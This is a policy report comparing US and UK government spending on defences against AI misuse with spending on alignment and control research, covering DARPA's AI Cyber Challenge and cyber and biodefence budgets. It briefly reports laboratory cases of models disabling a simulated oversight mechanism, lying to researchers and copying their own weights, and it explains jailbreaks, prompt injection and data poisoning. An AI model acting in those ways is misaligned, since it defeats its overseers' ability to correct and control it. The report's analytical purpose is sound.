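# Government spending on AI misuse defences compared with alignment research: how large the gap is and how well it can be measured

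## What counts as misuse defence, and what counts as alignment research?

People can use artificial intelligence (AI) to do serious harm, for instance to break into computer networks or to work towards a biological weapon. An AI system can also do serious harm by acting in ways that nobody intended, and the people responsible for it may be unable to stop it. Governments pay for protection against both. The United States and the United Kingdom publish enough about their budgets for an outsider to attempt to compare the spending, but the result depends heavily on how the outsider classifies each programme, and much of the relevant work could fit either category.

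### The two risks

Misuse is harm that people do by deliberately using an AI system as a tool. For example, a criminal gang might use a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and write a program that exploits it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes a competition in which one AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It also reports that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. The evidence on biology is weaker. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon, but the tests did not show that they would.

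Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) told to keep a company's service running might switch off the monitoring software that would have halted it. Researchers have produced small versions of this in the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues describe models that were told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, and made false statements when the researchers confronted them. They use "loss of control" only for more serious cases, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The broader definition works better for budgets, because a grant for monitoring AI agents pays for the same work whether the failure it might prevent is small or catastrophic.

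Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. In this report, the term also includes research on keeping control of systems that may not do so, which some researchers treat as a separate field called "AI control". We group the two because they have the same customer and often the same funder, and because splitting them would leave very small numbers for each.

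The definitions overlap in one case, when a person instructs an AI system to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that AI systems ought to be free of it. This starts as misuse, but Bengio and colleagues list it among the routes to loss of control. A reliable way to shut the system down would help against both misuse and loss of control.

### What a government can buy

A government can defend against AI misuse without changing AI models, by paying for vaccines, sensors, software repairs and checks on orders for custom-made DNA. It can also pay for AI that helps defenders. The US military's research funder, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), did this with its AI Cyber Challenge, a prize competition for systems that find and repair software flaws. Finally, a government can pay for safeguards that make models refuse dangerous requests.

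The main things a government can buy to guard against loss of control are research and testing. The research directions that Bengio and colleagues survey include interpretability, which examines a model's internal components to understand why it behaves as it does, and scalable oversight, in which some AI systems supervise others. Other researchers monitor the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, or work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. A government can also restrict which systems an AI agent may access and what it may do in them. Such rules could matter a great deal, but they cost little to write and so barely show up in a budget.

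### Three levels on each side

Misuse defence and alignment research each have a narrow, a middle and a wide definition. Choosing among these is separate from deciding which category a programme belongs in.

| Level | Against misuse | Against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | AI-specific spending: money whose stated purpose is an AI risk, or the use of AI against the threat in question | Alignment research alone |
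| Middle | Related spending: money for a measure that AI makes more urgent but that exists without it, such as screening DNA orders | Alignment research plus AI institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks |
| Wide | General spending: money for a whole field, such as all biodefence or all cybersecurity | All public research on reliable or secure AI |

Each level in the right-hand column includes the one above it. In the left-hand column, AI-specific and related spending don't overlap, so readers can add them. But general spending already includes much of both, so adding all three would count some dollars twice.

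Three levels on each side make nine possible ratios, most of which compare different levels. Dividing all US biodefence spending by spending on alignment research alone gives a very large number, almost entirely because it compares a whole field with a small part of another. Ratios within a row are fairer, though the middle row is still flawed. AI institutes test models for misuse as well as for loss of control, so the right-hand column includes some money that belongs in the left.

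### Work that serves both sides

Four kinds of technical work cause most of the trouble.

Even interpretability, which seems the easiest work to classify as alignment research, could serve both purposes. Its best-known use is finding signs that a model is deceiving its operators, but a tool that reads a model's internal state could equally flag a user seeking help with a pathogen.

Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to behave safely when an adversary, usually a person, tries to make it misbehave. Some users "jailbreak" models by writing prompts that get around the safeguards, and defending against that is misuse defence. Prompt injection is harder to classify because it involves both a malicious person and a system that acts against its own user. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an AI agent reads the page and follows them. Bengio and colleagues also list hardening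 safeguards against attempts to undermine them as a way to manage a misaligned system, in which case the attempts may come from the model itself.

Tests for dangerous capabilities are even harder to classify, because a single test can measure both risks. The ability to break into servers, for example, makes an AI system useful to criminals and would also help it resist being shut down. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) puts tests for weapons knowledge, hacking and deception into one research priority. That makes sense for a research agenda, since the methods are much the same, but it does not help anyone separate spending on misuse defence from spending on alignment research.

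The security of AI systems is the last of the four. Kraprayoon calls for better protection of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. This is misuse defence, because a thief who has the weights can remove the safeguards. But Bengio and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which a model copied what it had been told were its own weights to a new server, and better protection would help prevent that too. Some security work is neither misuse defence nor alignment research in the narrow sense. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes SABER, a 24-month programme to build a team that attacks the military's own AI-enabled ground and air vehicles to find their weaknesses. SABER belongs only in the wide level on the right, as research on secure AI, because it deals with neither enemies using AI as a weapon nor vehicles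 escaping their operators' control in the sense alignment researchers mean.

### Three ways to assign the money

An accountant can code a mixed programme by its stated purpose, by the work that researchers do in it, or by splitting the sum.

Anyone can check coding by stated purpose against a public document, but officials choose the words, often for political reasons. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a press release of February 14, 2025, the UK government announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, with a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In the same release, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. Coding by stated purpose would shift the institute towards misuse on the day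 of the announcement, while coding by work done would leave it where it was, apart from a new team on criminal misuse.

Labels can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a call to universities, states that the objective of its "AI control" theme is to ensure reliable performance, which could describe almost any engineering project.

Classifying spending by the work done avoids these problems, but it requires a breakdown by project and someone to judge each project. Splitting a sum between the two categories requires knowing each category's share. There is a precedent for using shares supplied by agencies. *Federal Research and Development Funding*, in its fiscal year 2014 edition from the Congressional Research Service (the US Congress's in-house research office), generally relies on agencies to report the research share of accounts that also fund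 other things. Without such reporting, the shares are guesses, even if they look precise.

An invented example shows how much the choice of definitions affects the measured gap. A country spends $60 million a year on AI-specific misuse defence and $10 million on alignment research, a ratio of 6 to 1. It then adds a $10 million programme with the same three themes as DARPA's *AI Forge*: $5 million for interpretability, $2 million for AI control and $3 million for adversarial robustness.

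If the budget document describes the programme as protection against hostile use of AI, coding by stated purpose puts all $10 million under misuse defence. If the document instead gave the purpose as "keeping advanced AI under human control", all of it would count as alignment research. Coding by work done would count the $3 million for robustness as misuse defence, assuming those researchers study jailbreaks, and the other $7 million as alignment research. A split that divides interpretability and robustness equally between the two categories, and assigns all of AI control to alignment, gives $4 million for misuse defence and $6 million for alignment research.

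| Coding rule | Misuse defence | Alignment research | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose, "hostile use" | $70m | $10m | 7.0 |
| Stated purpose, "human control" | $60m | $20m | 3.0 |
| Work done | $63m | $17m | 3.7 |
| Split | $64m | $16m | 4.0 |

Nobody has spent a dollar differently in any of these rows. The general form is

R = (M + (1 − a)P) / (A + aP)

where M is other misuse spending, A is other alignment spending, P is the mixed programme and a is the share of it that goes to alignment. What makes R jump about is the size of P compared with A. If the country were ten times as generous, with $600 million and $100 million, the same $10 million programme could only move the ratio between about 5.5 and 6.1. So the coding rule matters most when alignment spending is small, because then one ambiguous programme can be as large as everything else on that side.

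Classifying spending by the work it funds fits the question most closely, and is the preferred method where an agency publishes amounts by theme. Where only a programme total is public, the programme's stated purpose can be used instead. Dividing a total between the two categories is reliable only when the agency provides the shares. If it is still unclear where a large programme belongs, the ratio should be given twice, once with the programme counted as misuse defence and once as alignment research.

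### How health-security analysts handled the same problem

Biodefence had this difficulty long before AI did. A hospital that prepares for a mass-casualty event is preparing for both an anthrax attack and a hurricane. After 2001, analysts in Baltimore began to publish yearly counts of US government spending on defence against biological attack, and they had to decide how to classify spending on this kind of hospital preparation.

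Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, gave two totals. A programme counts as "solely" biodefence if it focuses entirely on preventing, preparing for or mitigating deliberate biological threats to civilians. Their examples include BioWatch, which detects biological agents, and research on smallpox and anthrax vaccines. A programme has both biodefence and other goals if at least one major element relates specifically to biodefence but it also serves, say, public health or general science. The Hospital Preparedness Program is one of these. They left out three kinds of spending altogether:

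- programmes for all hazards without biodefence in the mission or project description
- funding just for pandemic influenza
- programmes specific to soldiers, with no civilian application

For fiscal year 2014, the United States planned to spend $6.69 billion on biodefence by the wide count and $835 million by the strict count. Both figures are defensible, though one is eight times the other. The gap was proportionally larger at the Department of Health and Human Services, where only $255 million of the $4.1 billion in the wide count was solely for biodefence.

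Sell and Watson did not try to split the mixed programmes, but counted each one in full in the wide total and left it out of the strict one. For the invented AI programme, leaving it out of both sides keeps the ratio at 6.0, and counting it in full on both sides lowers the ratio to 3.5. Counting it twice is defensible if the aim is to show how much money goes to programmes that address each risk, but the two sides then add up to more than the government spent.

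Later editions of the series covered all of health security and replaced the two-way division with five categories, assigning each programme by its major focus. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (2018) lists them as biosecurity, radiological and nuclear security, chemical security, pandemic influenza and emerging diseases, and multiple hazards and general preparedness. The last category made up 56% of the $13.6 billion request. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, put biosecurity at around 13% of $12.9 billion in fiscal year 2017, or about $1.7 billion. That figure isn't comparable with the strict $835 million of three years earlier, because the newer category includes accidental releases and can include programmes that also serve other purposes.

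The analysts compiled these counts by reading agency budget documents and contacting officials. Watson and Watson note that neither the White House budget office nor Congress officially tracked health-security programmes as a whole. Sell and Watson report that the Department of Homeland Security could not provide complete data, and that agencies had merged several biodefence programmes into larger budget lines, which made funding look higher than before. AI spending has no comparable series of yearly counts, so errors of this kind are harder to catch.

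### Budget words

A US budget figure can refer to any of several stages in the life of the money, and the amounts can differ a lot.

A *fiscal year* is an accounting year. In the United States it starts on October 1 and is numbered by the year it ends, so fiscal year 2027 (FY2027) began on October 1, 2026. The British government's runs from April 1 to March 31, so British and American figures for "2026" cover different months.

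A *request* is what the president asks Congress for, and Congress often ignores it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found that the FY2018 request proposed cutting health security by $1.25 billion, but Congress rejected many of the reductions. The Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* reports that Congress gave those departments 8.9% more discretionary money the following year than the president had requested.

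An *authorization* is a law that permits spending up to some amount but provides no money. To provide the money, Congress must pass an *appropriation*, normally through 12 regular bills a year. Project BioShield, for example, buys drugs and vaccines against biological and other weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* (2014), Congress authorized $2.8 billion for the program for FY2014 through FY2018, an average of $560 million a year, but the president requested $250 million for the first of those years.

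Congress usually passes appropriations late. The FY2019 act for labor, health and education was the first since the FY1997 cycle to provide full-year funding for those areas by the start of the fiscal year. Until a final act passes, agencies run on temporary measures called continuing resolutions. The figures can also change afterwards. The FY2013 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development Funding* mentions rescissions, in which Congress takes money back, transfers, which move money between accounts, and reprogramming, which moves it within an account.

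An *obligation* is a binding commitment, such as a signed contract or an awarded grant, though the cash may follow years later. *Outturn* is the British term for what a department actually spent, which is known only after the financial year ends. A table can easily mix figures from different budget stages. The one in Sell and Watson has actual spending up to FY2012, an estimate for FY2013 and a request for FY2014, with each column labelled.

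The easiest mistake to make is comparing a multi-year total with an annual figure. Governments often announce the total because it is bigger. In a 2004 law, Congress gave BioShield $5.6 billion, released in three instalments for use over ten years. The last instalment, nearly $2.2 billion for use over five years, was counted in FY2009. In Sell and Watson's strict count, biodefence funding therefore rose from $615 million in FY2008 to $2.78 billion in FY2009, then fell to $435 million in FY2010. Actual spending did not rise and fall this way, and Sell and Watson warn that BioShield's allocation in a given year does not reflect what the programme spent that year. Dividing a multi-year total by its number of years gives only an average, but that average can be compared with an annual budget.

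## How much do governments spend on defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks?

The clearest figure is the $29.5 million in prize money for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ran for two years and ended in August 2025. The US government's total request for cybersecurity and military cyber operations in FY2027 is about $32.7 billion, more than a thousand times as much. Neither figure is a good measure of spending on defence against AI-enabled attacks. AIxCC used AI to protect software against every kind of attacker, so it may not count as spending on AI misuse defence, and most of the $32.7 billion would probably be in the budget even if language models did not exist. Both figures cover only the US and can't be used to estimate British or EU spending.

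### How the AI Cyber Challenge worked

DARPA ran AIxCC with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a research funder inside the US health department. The teams built "cyber reasoning systems", programs that combine large language models with other methods of finding bugs. Each system received the source code of a real program and had to find and fix its security flaws without human help. The code came from open-source projects, which anyone can read and reuse. Banks, utilities and hospitals depend on these projects.

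The organisers planted flaws in copies of this code so that they could score each system against a known number. Nobody knows how many real flaws a large program contains, so they could not measure what share of those a system had found.

In the August 2024 semifinal, DARPA (2024) tested nearly 40 systems on altered versions of five software projects, including the Linux kernel (the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet) and SQLite3 (a small database engine used in billions of devices). The top seven teams advanced to the final, for which DARPA (2025) planned three practice rounds and one scored round. Systems could score by finding a flaw, patching it without breaking the program, or judging whether a bug report was correct. To prove a flaw existed, a system had to supply an input that crashed the program. A patch earned three times as many points as finding a flaw,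 and parts of the score decreased over time.

That weighting affects how to classify this spending, because an attacker can use a newly found flaw but has no use for a patch.

### What the systems found

The results of the final come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The semifinal total and the patching times come from programme manager Andrew Carney's award-day slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

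| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

Many accounts of the final give lower percentages because they use the organisers' original count of 70 planted flaws, which DARPA corrected to 63 after a recount. CyberScoop's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* gives the original results of 77% found and 61% patched. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in a competition. If that competition was AIxCC, the figure is out of date and is the combined result of seven teams' systems, not one agent's.

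The 86% figure pools the results of seven teams whose scores varied widely. Team Atlanta won with 393 points, the runner-up had 219, and the last team had fewer than 10. A hospital that installed just one of these systems could not count on it to find 86% of the vulnerabilities in its software.

The real flaws are a better test of usefulness, though there were only 18. Twelve were in Java programs and six were in programs written in C, the language of the Linux kernel and much other basic software. The systems produced patches for 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C ones. They had done about equally well in both languages on planted flaws, so either the real C flaws were harder or six is too few to show a difference between the languages. The teams used models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the same designs would probably do better with newer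 models.

DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task and compares this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. In Carney's slides, the $152 is the cost of each success, which can be a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, a verdict on a bug report or a bundle of these. How the organisers calculated the figure is unclear. The slides put the total cost of computing and language models in the final round at $359,000, which at $152 each would pay for almost 2,400 successes. That seems far too many for seven teams and 63 planted flaws. The language models alone cost $82,000, enough for about 540 successes, which is more plausible.

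The $152 covers running a finished system but not the two years the teams spent building their systems. A bounty has to pay for the finder's time, so the comparison makes the systems look cheaper than they are.

### The prize money

The published prizes add up to the full $29.5 million. Granted AI's *1,000+ Opportunities*, a list of research funding that appears to repeat DARPA's own description, puts $7 million in an early phase for small businesses. The seven semifinal winners were due $2 million each, or $14 million in total. The top three teams in the final won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

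| Item | Amount | Part of the $29.5m? |
|---|---|---|
| Small-business prizes | $7.0m | Yes |
| Semifinal prizes | $14.0m | Yes |
| Final prizes | $8.5m | Yes |
| Extra prizes for deployment | $1.4m | No |
| ARPA-H's commitment | $20.0m | Partly |
| AI companies' credits for the final | $1.05m | No, private money |

ARPA-H's $20 million is the item most likely to be counted twice. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* describes it as a contribution to the prizes and to getting the technology into use. The three stages account for all of the $29.5 million, so that total already includes whatever ARPA-H put into the prizes, but not what it put into getting the technology into use. ARPA-H does not give the split, so public money for prizes and deployment together was between $30.9 million and $50.9 million. The top of that range assumes that ARPA-H put nothing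 into the prizes, which contradicts its own account.

The $1.4 million is new money that the two agencies announced at the final for teams that get their systems working in software that critical infrastructure uses. It looks small compared with the problem. According to CyberScoop, the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, said at the award ceremony that patching a flaw takes an average of 491 days in health care, against 60 to 90 days in most other industries, partly because hospitals cannot switch their machines off. AIxCC's systems submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes, so the delay in hospitals evidently comes from something other than writing the patch.

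Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in credits for using their models in the final, or $50,000 per team. These credits helped the competition but are not government spending.

Prizes are also only part of what a competition costs. Somebody had to choose the projects, write realistic flaws, build the scoring system and check the results. DARPA's and ARPA-H's announcements do not put a price on any of this. HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology*, a commercial site's summary of a DARPA budget line, includes a project on "AI-driven automated vulnerability discovery and remediation", which is almost certainly AIxCC. But the summary has dollar amounts only for the whole line, $317.9 million in FY2024 and $364.8 million in FY2025, and the line also pays for quantum computing and much else. (The request for FY2026 is zero, because DARPA moved the work to other accounts.)

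AIxCC cost at least $29.5 million, an average of $14.75 million a year over two years, though the payments were not split evenly between the semifinal in FY2024 and the final in FY2025.

### Is AIxCC spending on AI misuse?

AIxCC counts as AI-specific spending because it uses AI against the threat, but hardly because of its stated purpose. DARPA's case for the competition is that critical software is full of flaws and that people repair them too slowly and at too high a price. Attackers' use of AI comes up in a single clause of the announcement of the results, where DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, calls the need greater "especially as adversaries use AI to amplify their exploits". ARPA-H's case rests on a 300% rise in ransomware attacks on health care over ten years, and for most of those years criminals had no language models worth using. (Ransomware locks up a victim's files until the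 victim pays.)

DARPA would probably have wanted these tools even if attackers had never used AI, because once a flaw is repaired and users have installed the patch, attackers can't exploit it, whether or not they use AI.

If attackers can use AI to find flaws faster than defenders can repair them by hand, automatic repair would still be a defence against AI misuse, regardless of what DARPA wrote in its press release. In *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton* (2026), Sutton, the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, told a House committee that attackers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using AI in cyber operations. Her evidence came from industry, including a February 2026 report by Google that attackers were using its Gemini model at every stage of an operation.

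This is a good argument about what the tools are useful for, but it is too broad to use as a rule for sorting budgets. AI can make almost any attack faster, so by the same reasoning every firewall and password reset would count as AI misuse defence.

AIxCC also addresses only part of the threat Sutton describes. She lists AI that writes malicious software, picks victims and composes convincing phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords. She adds that North Korean workers have used AI to invent false identities and get hired by Western firms, a fraud that AIxCC's tools for repairing C and Java code do not address.

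AIxCC can also help attackers. DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software so that defenders could use them at once, but attackers can download them too. When a system proves a flaw by crashing the program, it completes the first part of what an attacker needs to do. The heavy weighting towards patches makes AIxCC mainly, but not purely, defensive.

The fairest approach is to give two counts for AIxCC, as for other programmes that could be classified either way. The generous count includes its $29.5 million as AI-specific spending, while the strict count, which covers only money aimed at attackers who use AI, treats it as related spending.

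### Later DARPA programmes, and the contrast with SABER

DARPA has continued to fund work that combines AI and cybersecurity. The budget line that seems to have funded AIxCC also covers AI agents that defend networks against "advanced persistent threats", skilled groups that break in and stay hidden for a long time. HigherGov's *Advanced Enabling Technologies* puts a newer line at $345.6 million in the FY2026 request. That line includes the rapid delivery of AI-driven cyber tools for "full-spectrum" operations, which cover attack as well as defence. It also includes lasers, microchips and battlefield communications.

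The same mixture appears in DARPA's calls for proposals. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers ask industry for enabling technologies in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) reports a December 2025 call that covers AI, secure software, "offensive and defensive cyber security" and information warfare. DARPA's *Bordeaux* (2026), issued in March 2026, invites proposals on cybersecurity, AI models and AI hardware, and has a classified addendum for bidders. To classify the spending under either call, an analyst would need to know the programme total, how much of it went to defence, and how much of that defence money related to attackers using AI.

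SABER, the programme that attacks the military's own AI-enabled vehicles to find their weaknesses, is easier to classify. AIxCC uses AI to protect ordinary software, whereas SABER protects AI from people who want to fool or steal it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) describes these attacks. An enemy might corrupt the data a system learns from (data poisoning), paint or stick a pattern on an object so that a drone's camera fails to recognise it, or copy the model.

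In each case the AI is the target of the attack, not the means of carrying it out. Sutton blurs this difference when she calls for securing AI models "from attack and misuse", and a budget analyst searching for "misuse" could easily count SABER's funding as misuse defence by mistake. The only sum in the report on BAE Systems is the company's $3.9 million contract. That is the value of one contract, not the cost of the whole programme, and DARPA may award more.

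### The general cybersecurity totals

US cybersecurity funding comes in two large blocks, military and civilian. The *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) from the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense now uses) puts the military request for "cyberspace activities" at $20.5 billion. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, breaks down that figure, and the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* (2025) gives the previous year's figures.

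| Defence request | FY2026 | FY2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | $9.1bn | $12.1bn | +33% |
| Cyberspace operations | $5.4bn | $7.7bn | +43% |
| Research and development | $0.61bn | $0.63bn | +3% |
| Total | $15.1bn | $20.5bn | +36% |

MeriTalk does not label the $12.1 billion, but the items in it match those the Congressional Research Service lists under cybersecurity. Both totals are budget requests, and the FY2026 total includes classified programmes.

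The operations row covers both offensive and defensive operations, so it should not count as defence without a closer look. Leaving it out entirely is too strict, since some of the money funds teams that hunt for intruders. For an estimate of spending on protection alone, however, the $12.1 billion figure is a better starting point than the $20.5 billion.

The department has not clearly tied the 36% one-year rise to AI. It describes the purpose of the money in the same sentence in both years, without mentioning AI: to "defend and disrupt" advanced adversaries, to speed up the move to "zero trust" security (designing a network on the assumption that intruders are already inside), and to protect infrastructure and defence companies. Sutton did tell Congress, in the same month as the request, that AI is changing the threat. But when lawmakers asked about the increase, Sutton talked about an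 overhaul of the cyber forces and the training of their people. Spending on research and development, where one would expect to find a successor to AIxCC, has hardly grown.

The department's overview also includes a $58.5 billion request for artificial intelligence. About $46 billion of it is for computing infrastructure, and much of the rest is for putting AI into military systems. This money is for using AI, so very little of it counts as spending on either misuse defence or alignment research.

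Civilian departments seem to be moving the other way. GovWin's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets Vary Widely in the FY 2027 Budget* (2026), an analysis for government contractors, uses a White House budget table to compare the FY2027 request of $12.2 billion with an estimated $12.5 billion in FY2026, a fall of 1.8%. However, the White House had requested only $11.7 billion for FY2026, so the request itself rose by about 4%.

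Individual departments' requests change much more than the total. The Justice Department's cybersecurity request rises by a third, to $1.3 billion, while the health department's falls by 10%, to $821 million. The Department of Homeland Security remains the largest civilian spender at about $3 billion, down 7%. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency is the main civilian body for protecting federal networks and helping infrastructure companies. FedScoop reports that the administration wants to cut that agency's budget by $707 million, which is 24 times the AIxCC prize fund.

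The $32.7 billion is the sum of the military and civilian requests. Counting only the defensive part of the military request reduces the total to $24.3 billion. AIxCC's yearly average is about 1/1,600 of that smaller total.

The other 1,599 dollars also provide some defence against AI-enabled attacks. A zero-trust network, for example, limits what an intruder can reach, which helps just as much when the intruder is using a language model. Cybersecurity spending is therefore hard to divide into AI-specific, related and total spending. In biology, a related measure such as checking DNA orders is separate enough to be counted on its own, but nearly all cybersecurity spending is related, so the middle level is almost as large as the total. That leaves a choice between a narrow figure in the tens of millions of dollars, which may be zero, and a broad figure in the tens of billions, most of which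 is spent for purposes other than countering AI misuse.

All the FY2027 figures are requests from April 2026, so they exclude anything the government has since decided to spend on defence against AI-enabled attacks.

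## How much do governments spend on AI-related biological threats and DNA synthesis screening?

The US government spends billions of dollars a year preparing for biological threats, but published documents link almost none of that money to AI. Congress gave the main preparedness agency $3.69 billion for FY2026. The clearest AI-specific item is a 2024 request for $37 million to test whether AI models could help people make weapons. Judging by later budget tables, Congress apparently never added the money. Screening DNA orders counts as related spending, but private companies pay most of the cost.

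### What the $3.69 billion buys

The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) is the part of the US health department that prepares for attacks, epidemics and disasters. Its FY2026 operating plan (ASPR, 2026) lists an appropriation of $3,692.6 million, 1.6% more than the year before. The Congressional Research Service puts the president's request at $2,826 million, so the law he signed in February 2026 gave ASPR 31% more than he had requested.

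About 87% of the money goes to developing, buying and storing medical countermeasures, mainly vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays for late-stage trials and manufacturing. Project BioShield then buys the first supplies, and the Strategic National Stockpile stores them and replaces them when they expire. The Alliance for Biosecurity (2026), a coalition of drug companies and laboratories, argues that the government has to pay because many of these products have no viable commercial market. Its members would profit from the spending, but products such as botulism antitoxin do seem to have few other bulk buyers.

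The FY2027 request in ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) would cut the total by about 10%. It would also combine most salaries and central costs into one new budget line, so the middle column below shows the FY2026 figures regrouped in the same way.

| $ million | FY2026 appropriation | FY2026 restated | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 1,050 | 944 | 654 |
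| Project BioShield | 850 | 850 | 725 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 1,000 | 938 | 938 |
| Pandemic influenza | 308 | 308 | 308 |
| Health care readiness | 307 | 307 | 30 |
| Pandemic preparedness and biodefense | 10 | 2 | 327 |
| Everything else | 168 | 343 | 355 |
| Total | 3,693 | 3,693 | 3,337 |

The president wants to cut BARDA by $290 million. The first and last columns differ by $396 million, but the other $106 million is a change in bookkeeping.

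The "pandemic preparedness and biodefense" line is even more misleading. Its increase from almost nothing to $327 million pays for a national reserve of the active ingredients in essential medicines, which has little to do with biological weapons. The request would also abolish the Hospital Preparedness Program, which Sell and Watson counted as partly biodefence. An analyst who relied on the line names would report a surge in biodefence spending, even though the agency's budget for developing countermeasures fell by almost a third that year.

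The request mentions AI in connection with emPOWER, an ASPR programme that uses federal health data and AI to help local officials protect people at particular risk in a disaster. Because emPOWER uses AI for emergency planning, its funding does not count as spending on defences against AI misuse.

### The $66.9 billion estimate

The health department's agencies also occasionally publish an estimate of how much money they would need to prepare properly. The latest, ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), came out in July and covers ASPR, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration. It puts the need at $66.9 billion over FY2025 to FY2029. If funding stayed at the level the president proposed for FY2026, the agencies would fall $33.5 billion short.

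| $ billion | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 | FY2028 | FY2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies' estimate | 6.7 | 6.7 | 20.3 | 15.2 | 18.0 |
| Flat funding | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The first two columns are identical because they hold the enacted budget for FY2025 and the president's request for FY2026, so the whole shortfall falls in the last three years. Averaged over five years, $66.9 billion is $13.4 billion a year, double what the agencies received in FY2025 and well below what they say they need in any later year.

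Unlike a budget request, the estimate gives the agencies' "professional judgment" without accounting for competing priorities, and the president is free to ignore it. For FY2027 it lists $13.7 billion for BARDA, which seems to include BioShield and pandemic influenza, since the FY2025 amounts match if the three are added together. Three months earlier, the president had requested $1.7 billion for those three lines.

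The shortfall also depends on a baseline that Congress had already exceeded. The flat-funding row uses about $2.5 billion a year for BARDA, BioShield, pandemic influenza and the stockpile, but Congress provided $3.2 billion for them in FY2026. Holding funding at the FY2026 level would reduce the shortfall by about $2 billion, to $31.5 billion. Because the remaining shortfall is still so large, how "need" is defined matters more than this correction.

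The estimate of need is partly based on what Congress usually pays. ASPR scaled back its earlier estimates for one anthrax vaccine, one smallpox vaccine and two Ebola treatments because they did not fit past appropriations or existing manufacturing. Prashant Yadav, a specialist in the supply of countermeasures at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP that the document lacks a cohesive plan and that responsibility is too diffuse for the government to set clear priorities. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* also reports his view that a smaller sum from Congress would force tough choices.

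The $6.7 billion that the agencies received in FY2025 is the useful number for a comparison with alignment research. About $3.1 billion of it is also in ASPR's own budget, so combining the two without double counting gives roughly $7.2 billion for the health department. This isn't a full national total, because it leaves out the military's countermeasure programmes and emergency funding.

### Why most of this money would exist without AI

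The multiyear budget sorts its spending mainly by disease or type of threat. Some of the largest amounts are these:

| Threat | Estimated need, FY2025–FY2029 |
|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | $15.65bn |
| Drug-resistant bacteria and fungi | $4.46bn |
| Ebola, Marburg and related viruses | $2.95bn |
| Smallpox and related viruses | $2.26bn |
| Other priority virus families | $1.42bn |
| Anthrax | $1.40bn |
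| Chemical agents | $1.13bn |
| Botulism | $0.36bn |

Much of the remainder is for technologies that would work against many threats at once.

Influenza outbreaks happen without terrorists or language models. Anthrax, botulism, smallpox and the Ebola family are closer to what people mean by biological weapons, but together they make up only about a tenth of the $66.9 billion, and Ebola also breaks out naturally. NIH's share includes work on tuberculosis and on pneumonia that patients catch in hospital. Some of the money is for non-biological threats, including the stockpile's containers of nerve-agent antidote, which are within an hour of more than 90% of Americans, and planned purchases of burn dressings.

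AI arguably makes this spending more valuable. If someone used AI to design a virus that no existing vaccine covers, a stockpile of smallpox vaccine would be useless, but a broad-spectrum antiviral or a quick way to make new vaccines might save many lives. About 65% of the estimated need is for emerging infections and technologies that work against several threats, so much of it could help in that situation.

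The $3.69 billion and the $6.7 billion are general spending. The money could help against an AI-enabled attack, but it wasn't provided for that reason. Congress set up BioShield in 2004, and the agencies now name new respiratory diseases and drug resistance as their highest priorities. Both would remain so even without further AI progress.

### British biological security spending

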